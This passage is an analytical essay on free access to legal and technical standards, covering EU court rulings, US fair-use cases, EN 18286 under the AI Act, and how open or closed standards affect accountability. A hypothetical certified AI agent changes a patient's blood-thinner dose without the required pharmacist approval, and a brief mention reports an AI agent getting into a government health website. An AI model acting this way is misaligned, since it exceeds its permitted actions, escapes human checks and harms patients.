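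If harmonised standards are part of the law, it is hard to explain why people should have to buy them. In 2018, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards on toys and chemicals under the EU's rules on access to official documents. The Commission refused. According to ILPLab (2025), a study of copyright in standards, the Commission argued that disclosure would conflict with the standards bodies' copyright. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

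The CJEU overturned that decision on 5 March 2024, in Case C-588/21 P. According to *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the Court reasoned roughly as follows. EU institutions may refuse to release a document to protect commercial interests, including copyright, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. Harmonised standards are part of EU law. The Commission starts, finances and supervises the drafting, and decides whether to cite the result. Companies may have no realistic alternative to following the standard, and other people need it to check whether a product meets the law. The rule of law requires free access to the law, and openness allows citizens to hold decision-makers to account. The Court concluded that an overriding public interest existed and that the Commission should have released the four standards.

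The Court didn't say directly whether the EU must publish every harmonised standard without waiting for a request, because the non-profits had asked for particular documents. It also declined to decide whether the standards bodies still have copyright in text that has become part of the law. Alexandru Soroiu argued on Verfassungsblog that the Court's reasoning pointed towards full publication in the Official Journal and undermined the copyright. CEN and CENELEC said the judgment didn't affect their copyright.

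### The cigarette case

The next case dealt in more detail with what people can do with a standard once they can read it. An EU directive of 2014 limits a cigarette's emissions to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide. It requires laboratories to measure these emissions by methods in certain ISO standards, which it names but doesn't reproduce. The EU had never published the text of those standards in its Official Journal.

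A Dutch foundation that campaigns against smoking among young people believed that the ISO method gave misleadingly low results. Many cigarette filters have tiny holes that dilute the smoke with air. The machine in the ISO method leaves these holes open, but a smoker's fingers and lips cover some of them. Suppose a hypothetical cigarette gives off 9 milligrams of tar on the machine and 15 when someone smokes it normally. It meets the 10-milligram limit under the ISO method but exceeds it under a method that blocks part of the filter.

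In 2018, the foundation asked the Dutch food and product safety authority to ensure that filter cigarettes met the limits. The authority refused, and the foundation went to court. In a first judgment in 2022, the CJEU said that such standards could bind the general public only if the EU had published them, but that companies with access to the official text were bound even without publication. The Rotterdam District Court then decided that the ISO standards were not enforceable against the foundation. It also accepted the foundation's objection to the method, finding the method inconsistent with the directive because it didn't take enough account of the part of the filter that a smoker blocks.

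The case went to a higher Dutch court, where the foundation faced the authority and several tobacco companies, including Philip Morris. That court asked the CJEU whether the outcome was still justified if the foundation had been able to read the ISO standards.

CJEU's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), the press release on the judgment of 21 April 2026 in Case C-155/24, reports the court's ruling that the foundation must have free access to the ISO standards so that it can use their methods to verify whether cigarettes comply with the limits. The court defined free access as "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". It added that the EU must pay for this access when EU law imposes obligations based on international standards to protect interests such as health.

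But the foundation couldn't use a different measuring method to have cigarettes taken off the market, because everyone in the case had had access to the official ISO text. Under the operative part of the CJEU's judgment in *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026), people who have had access can't avoid the ISO method by pointing out that the EU never published it. The Dutch court still has to decide the dispute, but it must follow this ruling.

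So the foundation has a right to check the cigarettes against a method that it considers wrong. Reading the standards left it worse off in one respect, because the Rotterdam court had refused to hold unpublished standards against it. The foundation now knows exactly how the machine treats the filter and can use this to campaign for a better method, but a court will not treat its own results from that method as a breach of the limits. The CJEU's ruling establishes how authorities must measure emissions under the directive, not how much tar reaches a smoker's lungs.

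AI standards could raise the same problem. A harmonised standard might, for example, test medical chatbots only with polite, ordinary questions. A patients' group with free access to the standard could show that it omits adversarial prompts, but a chatbot that passed would still conform. The group would be in a somewhat better legal position than the Dutch foundation, because the tobacco directive itself prescribes the ISO method, while the AI Act sets its own requirements and conformity with a harmonised standard creates only a rebuttable presumption that they are met. The group could argue that the chatbot fails the Act's robustness requirement despite passing the test. It would still have to persuade a regulator or a court, and the developer could cite its conformity with an official standard.

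### Free to read, but not to copy

The standards bodies have interpreted the judgments narrowly. According to IBF Solutions, a product-safety consultancy, national bodies at first set up websites where people could read only the four standards from the 2024 case. They have since added others. DIN lets people read standards on screen, but charges for downloading or printing them. The Swedish body, SIS, limits access to its *Portal for read-only access to national adoptions of specific harmonized European standards* to registered users reading for their own information, and warns that access may change with the law.

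Reading on screen is enough for someone who wants to check one clause. It's much less useful to a researcher who wants to use a computer program to compare ten standards, or to a campaign group that wants to publish the full text with comments. A reader who can't save a copy may also have trouble proving later what an old version required, and readers discovered the changes to Anthropic's policy by comparing versions.

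CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC welcome Court of Justice judgment confirming the current approach* says that the Court again avoided the question of copyright and left the protection untouched. That is a fair reading of the April judgment. The Court also did not require publication in the Official Journal, which Soroiu had argued for, because it accepted that an unpublished standard can bind people who have had access to it. But it did require access that is "general" and "effective", so someone could reasonably challenge a portal that offers only an eighth of the harmonised standards.

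ISO and the IEC want to limit the right from the other side. Many European standards are copies of theirs. Gornet and Maxwell put the share at almost a third of CEN's publications and 73% of CENELEC's. In September 2024, after the toy judgment, the Commission decided to grant access to some ISO and IEC standards as well, and in December the two organisations sued to annul the decision. EU General Court's *International Electrotechnical Commission and ISO v Commission* (2025), the official notice of Case T-631/24, lists their main arguments:

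- The 2024 judgment covered only European harmonised standards, and the Commission never assessed whether the public interest also justifies releasing international ones.
- The Commission copied their work without permission or fair compensation.
- It offered the standards to anyone in the world, including people to whom EU law doesn't apply.
- Disclosure conflicts with international trade agreements and harms the EU's international relations.

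The cigarette judgment weakens the first argument, because it required free access to standards that ISO itself had written. But an EU directive names those standards, so the judgment may not settle the status of an international standard that a European body has adopted under its own number. The judgment partly helps ISO and the IEC on money, since it requires the EU to pay the costs of free access, particularly where intellectual property rights protect the text. If the two organisations win, the public could have free access to AI standards written in Europe, such as EN 18286, but have to pay for those that Europe adopts from ISO.

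### American law protects the person who copies

American courts have treated the question as one of copyright. A standards body sues someone who has posted its standards online, and the defendant claims fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in 2023 that Malamud's organisation could post standards that governments had incorporated into law, because its purpose was not commercial.

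UpCodes was a harder case because it is a business. Anyone with a free account can read the standards on its building-code website, and paying customers get extra tools such as bookmarks and AI features. In 2024 it began posting ASTM standards, including ten that the 2018 building code incorporates. ASTM sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the copying until the court decided the case. The trial court refused, and the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the refusal in April 2026.

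The U.S. Copyright Office's summary explains how the Third Circuit applied the four fair use factors. ASTM writes standards to promote good industry practice, while UpCodes posts them to tell people what the law is, which requires copying the text. Technical standards are factual, so copyright protects them less strongly than a novel, and incorporation into law weakens the protection further. The court accepted UpCodes' copying of whole documents because the code had incorporated them whole. It accepted this even for the parts that aren't mandatory, since readers may need them to understand the rest.

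The court couldn't reach a clear answer on the fourth factor, harm to ASTM's market. A free copy can replace a paid one, but ASTM had already updated nine of the ten standards, and nobody had shown how much it still earned from the old editions or what share of its income came from standards incorporated into law. The court also recognised that the public could lose if ASTM earned too little to keep its standards up to date.

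The Third Circuit found only that UpCodes was *likely* to win on fair use, at an early stage and with many questions unanswered. Fair use is a defence to a claim of copyright infringement, so it does not affect ASTM's ownership of the text. KAN therefore overstates the ruling when it describes it as meaning that standards largely lose their copyright once they enter the law.

European judges require free access but have left the copyright in place, so a reader who finds a standard on a portal may not be allowed to repost it. American judges have let outsiders post the full text, but neither decision requires ASTM or a government to post anything. If nobody like Malamud or UpCodes posts a particular standard, an American reader may still have to buy it. If an American state required every hiring tool to meet ISO/IEC 42001, someone could rely on these decisions to post the text but would risk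 being sued.

### EN 18286, the first standard for the AI Act

EN 18286:2026 sets requirements for the quality management systems of companies that provide high-risk AI, such as AI used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first harmonised European standard for the AI Act. The standard gives companies a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, mainly to help them comply with Article 17 of the Act.

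CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274, which cites it. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. By the reasoning of the 2024 judgment, this citation makes EN 18286 part of EU law, so the public should be able to read the standard for free.

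The full text is also for sale as a PDF from an online standards shop (iTeh Standards, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The sale doesn't by itself breach the judgments, as long as people can also read the text somewhere without paying. The first place to look for free access is the portal of a European standards body, which may have the national edition. If it isn't there, a reader has strong grounds to request the text from the Commission, as the two non-profits did with the toy standards. A company that wants to keep, print or share a copy will probably need a licence.

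The legal benefit of a harmonised standard to companies is uncertain. The presumption of conformity that the Commission described in its request covers Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system, but not Article 17, which is about the company's management. The presumption also has little practical effect yet. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk AI to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

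Suppose a rejected job applicant suspects that recruitment software treated her unfairly. If she reads EN 18286, she can find out what procedures the company behind the software should have if it claims to meet the standard. The right to read the standard doesn't give her access to the company's records, which she would need to check whether it follows those procedures. As with ISO/IEC 42001, even full conformity wouldn't show that the product itself is good, or in this case that it ranks applicants fairly. She may learn more from the other standards that CEN and CENELEC are preparing for the Act, which cover subjects such as risk management, logging and cybersecurity.

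### The proposed new rules

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the EU's 2012 rules on standardisation and write the court rulings into law. Dedicated repositories would give people free access to standards developed under EU law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an*, a Romanian news report, puts the number of standards at about 3,650.

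Most of the proposal aims to speed up standards development. The Commission wants to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, and Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) reports that the Commission expects the whole reform to save businesses €300 million a year in compliance costs. That figure does not measure the value of free access or how much standards bodies would lose from it.

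Free access and speed may conflict. EPRS (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, says that the court rulings have complicated the publication of standards. Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, warns that uncertainty about funding and copyright threatens the supply of harmonised standards. For instance, if ISO refused to let Europe adopt its text without compensation, European experts might have to write a replacement. The best remedy is to decide who pays, and the cigarette judgment has already settled part of this by assigning the cost of access to the EU.

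The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to approve the proposal and may change it. What the final text means by "access" matters because a repository that let people download and quote standards would help outside scrutiny far more than 3,650 documents they can only view on a screen.

### AI standards that the right does not reach

The European judgments depend on a standard's role in law, and most AI safety schemes have no such role, even if customers value them. Gornet and Maxwell note that documents from IEEE and NIST are not harmonised standards, although they may influence the experts who write those standards.

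| Document | Does EU law rely on it? | What the public can demand under the judgments |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Yes, since October 2026 | Free access to the text |
| AI Act standards still in preparation | Only once the Commission cites them | Nothing before citation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, unless the Commission cites it or a law names it | Nothing; readers can buy it |
| AIUC-1, CertifAIEd, and the HITRUST and BSI certificates | No, they are voluntary | Nothing beyond what the owner publishes |
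| AILuminate's official prompts | No | Nothing |
| A developer's internal thresholds and tests | No | Nothing, though other laws may require a summary |

By the time a standard is cited, it is late to try to influence it. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) concerns the drafting stage, and a right to read the finished text doesn't give access to that stage.

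A voluntary scheme can become nearly unavoidable without any law. If every large hospital chain required AIUC-1, a small developer of medical chatbots would have to get the certificate or leave the market. It would be in a similar position to the toy manufacturers in the 2024 case, but the Commission would not have helped create the pressure, so the developer could hardly use that judgment to obtain AIUC's test scenarios. This could change if lawmakers gave such schemes a legal role. The October proposal would allow wider use of outside technical specifications under defined conditions, and Parliament and the Council could require every specification with legal effect to be free to read, whoever wrote it.

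Citizens may ask EU institutions for documents that those institutions hold, and the AI Office receives nearly complete frontier safety frameworks under the Code of Practice. But a developer could object that disclosure would harm its commercial interests. That objection failed in 2024 because the toy standards were part of the law, which Anthropic's or OpenAI's internal thresholds are not. Someone who wanted those thresholds would have to show another public interest that outweighs the company's, such as preventing a catastrophe, and officials might answer that publication would make a catastrophe more likely.

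The hardest case would be a harmonised standard with a secret test. If the Commission cited a standard that required chatbots to pass a set of private prompts like AILuminate's, the public could read the whole standard and still be unable to repeat the test. The CJEU said in the cigarette case that the foundation must be able to verify compliance by the prescribed method. A court that applied this literally might require the owner to release the prompts, which would ruin the test. It would be more workable to release old prompts after a delay and have a court-appointed expert check the current ones.

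## Accountability under open and closed standards compared

Someone who can read a standard may still have nobody to complain to when a company breaks it. The Dutch political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For an AI developer, the forum could be a court, a regulator, a certifier or a large customer. Publishing the standard gives the forum something to judge the developer against, but it doesn't create a penalty or oblige the developer to answer questions. A journalist who has read the standard can criticise the developer, but can't impose any penalty beyond bad publicity.

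A recent example is the Dumfries House Principles for AI, which King Charles III presented at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026 to executives from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One principle is that "developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) calls them accountability principles but reports that they aren't designed to shape future regulation. Unless someone decides what share is proportionate, a company that ignores the principle risks only its reputation.

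People who call a standard "open" may mean any of four things:

- The text is open if anyone can read the full specification.
- The drafting is open if outsiders can see who is writing the standard and what they disagree about, and can comment before it is final.
- The results are open if the public can see how each system did, including the ones that failed or lost their certificates.
- The enforcement is open if people harmed by a certified system can complain to someone who must decide, and can read the decision.

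A standard can be open in one of these ways and closed in the other three. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, makes a similar point about testing in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). She says outside testers can find faults in a model but "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she lists include measurement standards, ways to tell the right people about a failed check, a duty to fix the fault, and clarity about who is responsible for what.

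### The dose that nobody approved

Suppose a chain of clinics uses a certified AI agent to renew prescriptions. Under the standard, the agent should ask a pharmacist before changing a dose, and it passes if it does so in at least 99% of test cases. The agent then doubles a patient's dose of blood thinner without asking anyone, and she is hospitalized with internal bleeding.

What she can do about it depends partly on which of four arrangements produced the standard:

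- **Open text, open drafting:** anyone can read the standard, the minutes and the list of drafters.
- **Open text, closed drafting:** anyone can read the finished standard, but not how the drafters arrived at it.
- **Regulator-held text:** the developer, the assessor and a public regulator can read the standard, and the public can't.
- **Certifier-held text:** a private certifier owns the standard and shows it only to its clients and assessors.

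If the text is open, her lawyer can look it up and learn that the standard covers dose changes and allows 1% of them to go wrong. If the text is closed and a regulator holds it, she can complain, and an official can check the requirement without disclosing it to her. If a private certifier holds it, she may not know that the standard covers doses. She could sue, and a court might order the developer to hand over the standard, perhaps on condition that she keeps it confidential, but she would have to pay for a lawsuit before learning whether the document helps her.

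To show a breach, she also needs the agent's records, which the clinics and the developer hold under all four arrangements. Suppose they show that the agent changed 2,000 doses that year and failed to ask a pharmacist in 40 cases, or 2%. That is too far above the 1% limit to be bad luck, so if the real cases resemble those in the test, the agent would probably fail the test today. If the records show only 12 such cases, or 0.6%, the agent is within the limit and conforms to the standard even though it injured her.

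A patient who can read an open standard knows which records to ask for and what to compare them with. But without those records, she is less able to show a breach than a regulator who can read a confidential standard and demand the records. Even a government may struggle to get a prompt explanation. After an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website in 2026, the government called the incident unacceptable and its disclosure inadequate. A government review made 18 recommendations, including that Australia consider mandatory reporting of such incidents within a set time. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government announced on 10 November that it would legislate for independent evaluation, rapid reporting and "significant penalties", with a new regulator to enforce them. It has not yet said which models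 the rules will cover or when they will start.

### Challenging the standard itself

If the agent failed to ask in only 12 cases, the patient's real complaint is about the 1% limit. Under open drafting, she could read the minutes and might learn that a doctors' association wanted a limit of 0.1% and a developer's employee replied that no existing agent could meet it. She could take that exchange to a newspaper or a member of parliament. Under closed drafting, she would know the limit but not who had argued for it.

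The European standards for the AI Act come close to the second arrangement, in which the text is open but the drafting is closed. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The complaint was about JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that drafts these standards. The group said that the European Commission had not required the standards bodies to publish who sits on the committee or whose interests they represent, that the minutes were secret, and that large technology companies had too much influence.

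The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025 and sent the Commission 13 questions. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she points out that the drafters have to make discretionary choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical choices. The Commission had told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. She found this position hard to reconcile with recent court rulings.

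The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It accepted that it must monitor the drafting closely and check the result before citing a standard, but said that the technical content was a matter for the standards bodies, which are private. The Commission, which decides whether a standard gains legal effect, also said it held no documents showing the drafting experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform records only which national standards body appointed each expert.

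The Commission also declined to treat the drafts and minutes like finished standards. It said that the right of free access begins only once a standard is cited, so it has to refuse requests for preparatory documents, because releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

Corporate Europe Observatory had proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude people who work for AI developers, and with them much of the technical knowledge the committee needs. That is a good reason not to exclude them, but the committee wouldn't lose anyone if their employers were made public. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model. The two bodies sell standards, and it's hard to see how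 naming the employers would reduce those sales.

The evidence on whether large companies dominate the committee is mixed. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders can't check the results because the platform hosting them requires a login. "Independents" might also include consultants with corporate clients, and the campaigners want consultants to name their clients. The share of experts also doesn't measure influence, since a company can pay someone to work on a draft full-time. Gornet and Maxwell note that anyone can apply to take part through a national standards body, but the expert's institution has to pay a membership fee. However, a group representing small businesses leads the working group responsible for the risk-management and quality-management standards,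 and the EU gives a European consumer organisation an average of €1.37 million a year for its standards work.

Anyone can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry, but the patient would have had to do so before her injury, when she had no reason to know the draft existed. Once the Official Journal has cited the standard, only a member state or the European Parliament can formally object, so she would have to persuade one of them to take up her case. If either objects, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

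Experts inside the system can still catch faults. In February 2025, about a dozen EU officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together. The Commission also decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the AI Act's rules on quality management, partly because the standard and the Act use different concepts of risk. In its checklist for the final review, the Commission asks for reproducible tests, which would be hard to provide in a harmonised standard with secret prompts.

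In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), dated 30 April, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, wrote that the reply had clarified the Commission's oversight but that important issues remained. The courts had not decided whether the public interest might also justify releasing minutes and lists of participants. She asked to meet before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission could legally require more openness from the standards bodies. She also published a notice headlined "Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI", but she can only recommend changes. The European Ombudsman's case page still listed no outcome in mid-October. By then the Official Journal had cited EN 18286, so the first of these standards gained legal effect while the inquiry into its drafting was apparently still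 open. The Commission's October proposal for new standardisation rules includes transparency and accountability requirements, according to The Brussels Times, and could settle the question of openness for later standards.

A closed standard is even harder to challenge. If a regulator holds the standard and considers 1% acceptable, the patient can complain to her member of parliament, but neither of them knows what the limit is. A private certifier can change the limit whenever it likes, but it is paid by the developers who would have to meet a stricter one.

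### Who pays, and who switches the agent off

Courts usually decide compensation, applying the ordinary law on negligence or defective products. The standard is only part of the evidence, and it can help either side. If there were 40 unapproved changes, the patient could argue that the developer ignored a rule it had promised to follow, but if there were 12, the developer could argue that it had met an official standard. In Europe, the presumption of conformity would strengthen that defence. Open text can therefore help a developer defend itself even when the standard is weak.

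A patient injured by a certified agent may have no contract with the certifier, so even a careless certifier might owe her nothing. But a private scheme can be better at compensating victims than a public one. If the certificate came with liability insurance, as AIUC's can, and the policy covers her claim, the insurer may pay her. A patient injured by an agent that met a fully open standard might win in court but collect nothing if the developer is small and has no insurance or money.

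The other clinics also need someone to stop the agent before it changes more doses. A regulator with the right powers can order this without publishing anything, and publishing a standard does not give anyone those powers. A certifier can withdraw its certificate, but the clinics may carry on using the agent. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 30 November for the US government to have the authority to temporarily halt development of the most powerful models.

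### An open framework that nobody can fail

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is a hard case for the view that open standards are more accountable. Its text and drafting are about as open as a standard's can be. NIST published it in January 2023 after public workshops and several rounds of comment on drafts, and anyone can download it for free.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework groups its advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation should, for example, understand the setting in which people will use its system, measure the risks, and decide which to deal with first. The framework is voluntary and doesn't prescribe how much risk is acceptable. NIST offers no certification against it.

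If the developer of the prescription agent had advertised that it "follows the NIST framework", the patient could read the whole framework and probably find nothing the developer had clearly violated. A developer that set its own limit at 1% and wrote down its reasons would have done much of what the framework recommends. NIST isn't a regulator, so it wouldn't hear her complaint. She might do better with a certifier-held standard that had a real pass mark, if a court made the developer disclose it.

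NIST wrote the framework as guidance for organisations of every kind, so its lack of a pass mark is not a fault. But any pass mark then has to come from the certifier, as with BSI's risk-management certificate, and the certifier may keep it secret.

Senator Maria Cantwell proposed on 7 October 2026 to give NIST a stronger role. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that NIST would write standards for systems capable of causing catastrophic harm, and that independent auditors would check before release whether developers had met the federal safeguards. Developers would have to give the auditors access and report serious incidents. The plan, which is still only a proposal, also calls for a way to challenge decisions influenced by AI in areas such as health care. This part would matter most to the patient, because a prescription agent wouldn't normally count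 as capable of causing catastrophic harm.

### The leading labs' own standards body

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies with the most capable models, began planning their own standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the collaboration. The companies are basing the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the labs had originally wanted federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan to launch without federal oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

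According to 李's Chinese account of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would support third-party testing before release, set incident-reporting rules, accredit auditors, and spell out what the labs' earlier voluntary promises require. The planners had not decided whether SAFA would run tests itself. The White House had considered a joint public-private body, but it told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

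The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. SAFA would have no such agency overseeing it, so its founders could end up judging themselves.

The founders would also be setting rules for their competitors, because SAFA would decide which models are advanced enough to need evaluation. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round, but could come under the rules later. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear a barrier to competitors, especially open-source ones. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says that many of the companies' views on safety are sincere, but that commercial interests matter too. The article also cites Mozilla's estimate that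 openly available models are only a little over four months behind the best closed American ones. A costly standard could therefore protect the leaders' sales while open models are close behind. That gives outsiders a reason to watch SAFA closely, though it doesn't prove that the founders intend to shut anyone out.

The nuclear industry offers some support for the idea. In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety at one another's plants. Public support for nuclear power had fallen from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, so an accident at one plant had hurt every company. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* argues that AI companies have a similar interest in policing each other. INPO keeps its ratings of individual plants confidential, which may make staff franker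 with inspectors. But a federal regulator with the power to shut plants down has backed INPO throughout, so the example is better evidence for closed reviews backed by a regulator than for an industry body on its own.

李 reports that SAFA's membership rules were still undecided and mentions no decision on publishing its standards or results. The three companies had apparently announced neither by early December. If SAFA publishes the standards but not the drafts, it will resemble the European arrangement without the Commission's oversight. If it publishes neither, it will be another private certifier with closed standards, and a patient harmed by a model that one of its auditors had approved would be no better able to find out why.

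### The four arrangements side by side

In the table, "E" marks entries that rest at least partly on evidence, and "A" marks those that rest on argument alone. Nobody has run a controlled comparison of the four arrangements for AI, so the evidence comes from individual cases and related fields. A public text helps with enforcement only if someone has the power to enforce it.

| Arrangement | Correction of errors | Resistance to capture | Resistance to gaming | Access to remedy | Speed of revision |
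|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open text, open drafting | Good if someone does the work; OpenAI's audit of the public SWE-bench Verified took 18 months to appear (E) | Fairly good; outsiders can see who wanted what, but participation costs time and money (A) | Poor for published test items, which models memorise (E) | Good if there is a court or regulator to use it; NIST's framework gives a victim nothing to enforce (E) | Probably slow, because many people comment (A) |
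| Open text, closed drafting | Good after publication; outsiders see few mistakes before the public enquiry (A) | Weaker, because the public can't see whom the drafters work for (A) | Poor for published test items, for the same reason (E) | As above for compensation; in the EU, only governments and Parliament can formally object to a cited standard (E) | Slow in Europe, at six years on average (E) |
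| Regulator-held text | Depends on the officials; the Commission's review of draft AI standards found several faults (E) | Depends on the regulator's independence, which the public can't easily judge (A) | Good while the test items stay secret from developers (A) | A regulator can act for everyone; a victim who disagrees with it has little to go on (A) | Can be fast if the regulator has enough staff (A) |
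| Certifier-held text | Depends on the owner; Epoch AI eventually found faults in 42% of FrontierMath's problems (E) | Weak if developers choose and pay the assessor, as with auditors in Gujarat (E) | Good unless a client sees the items, as OpenAI did with most of FrontierMath (E) | Poor without a lawsuit, though insurance may help (A) | Fast, because the owner needs nobody's consent (A) |
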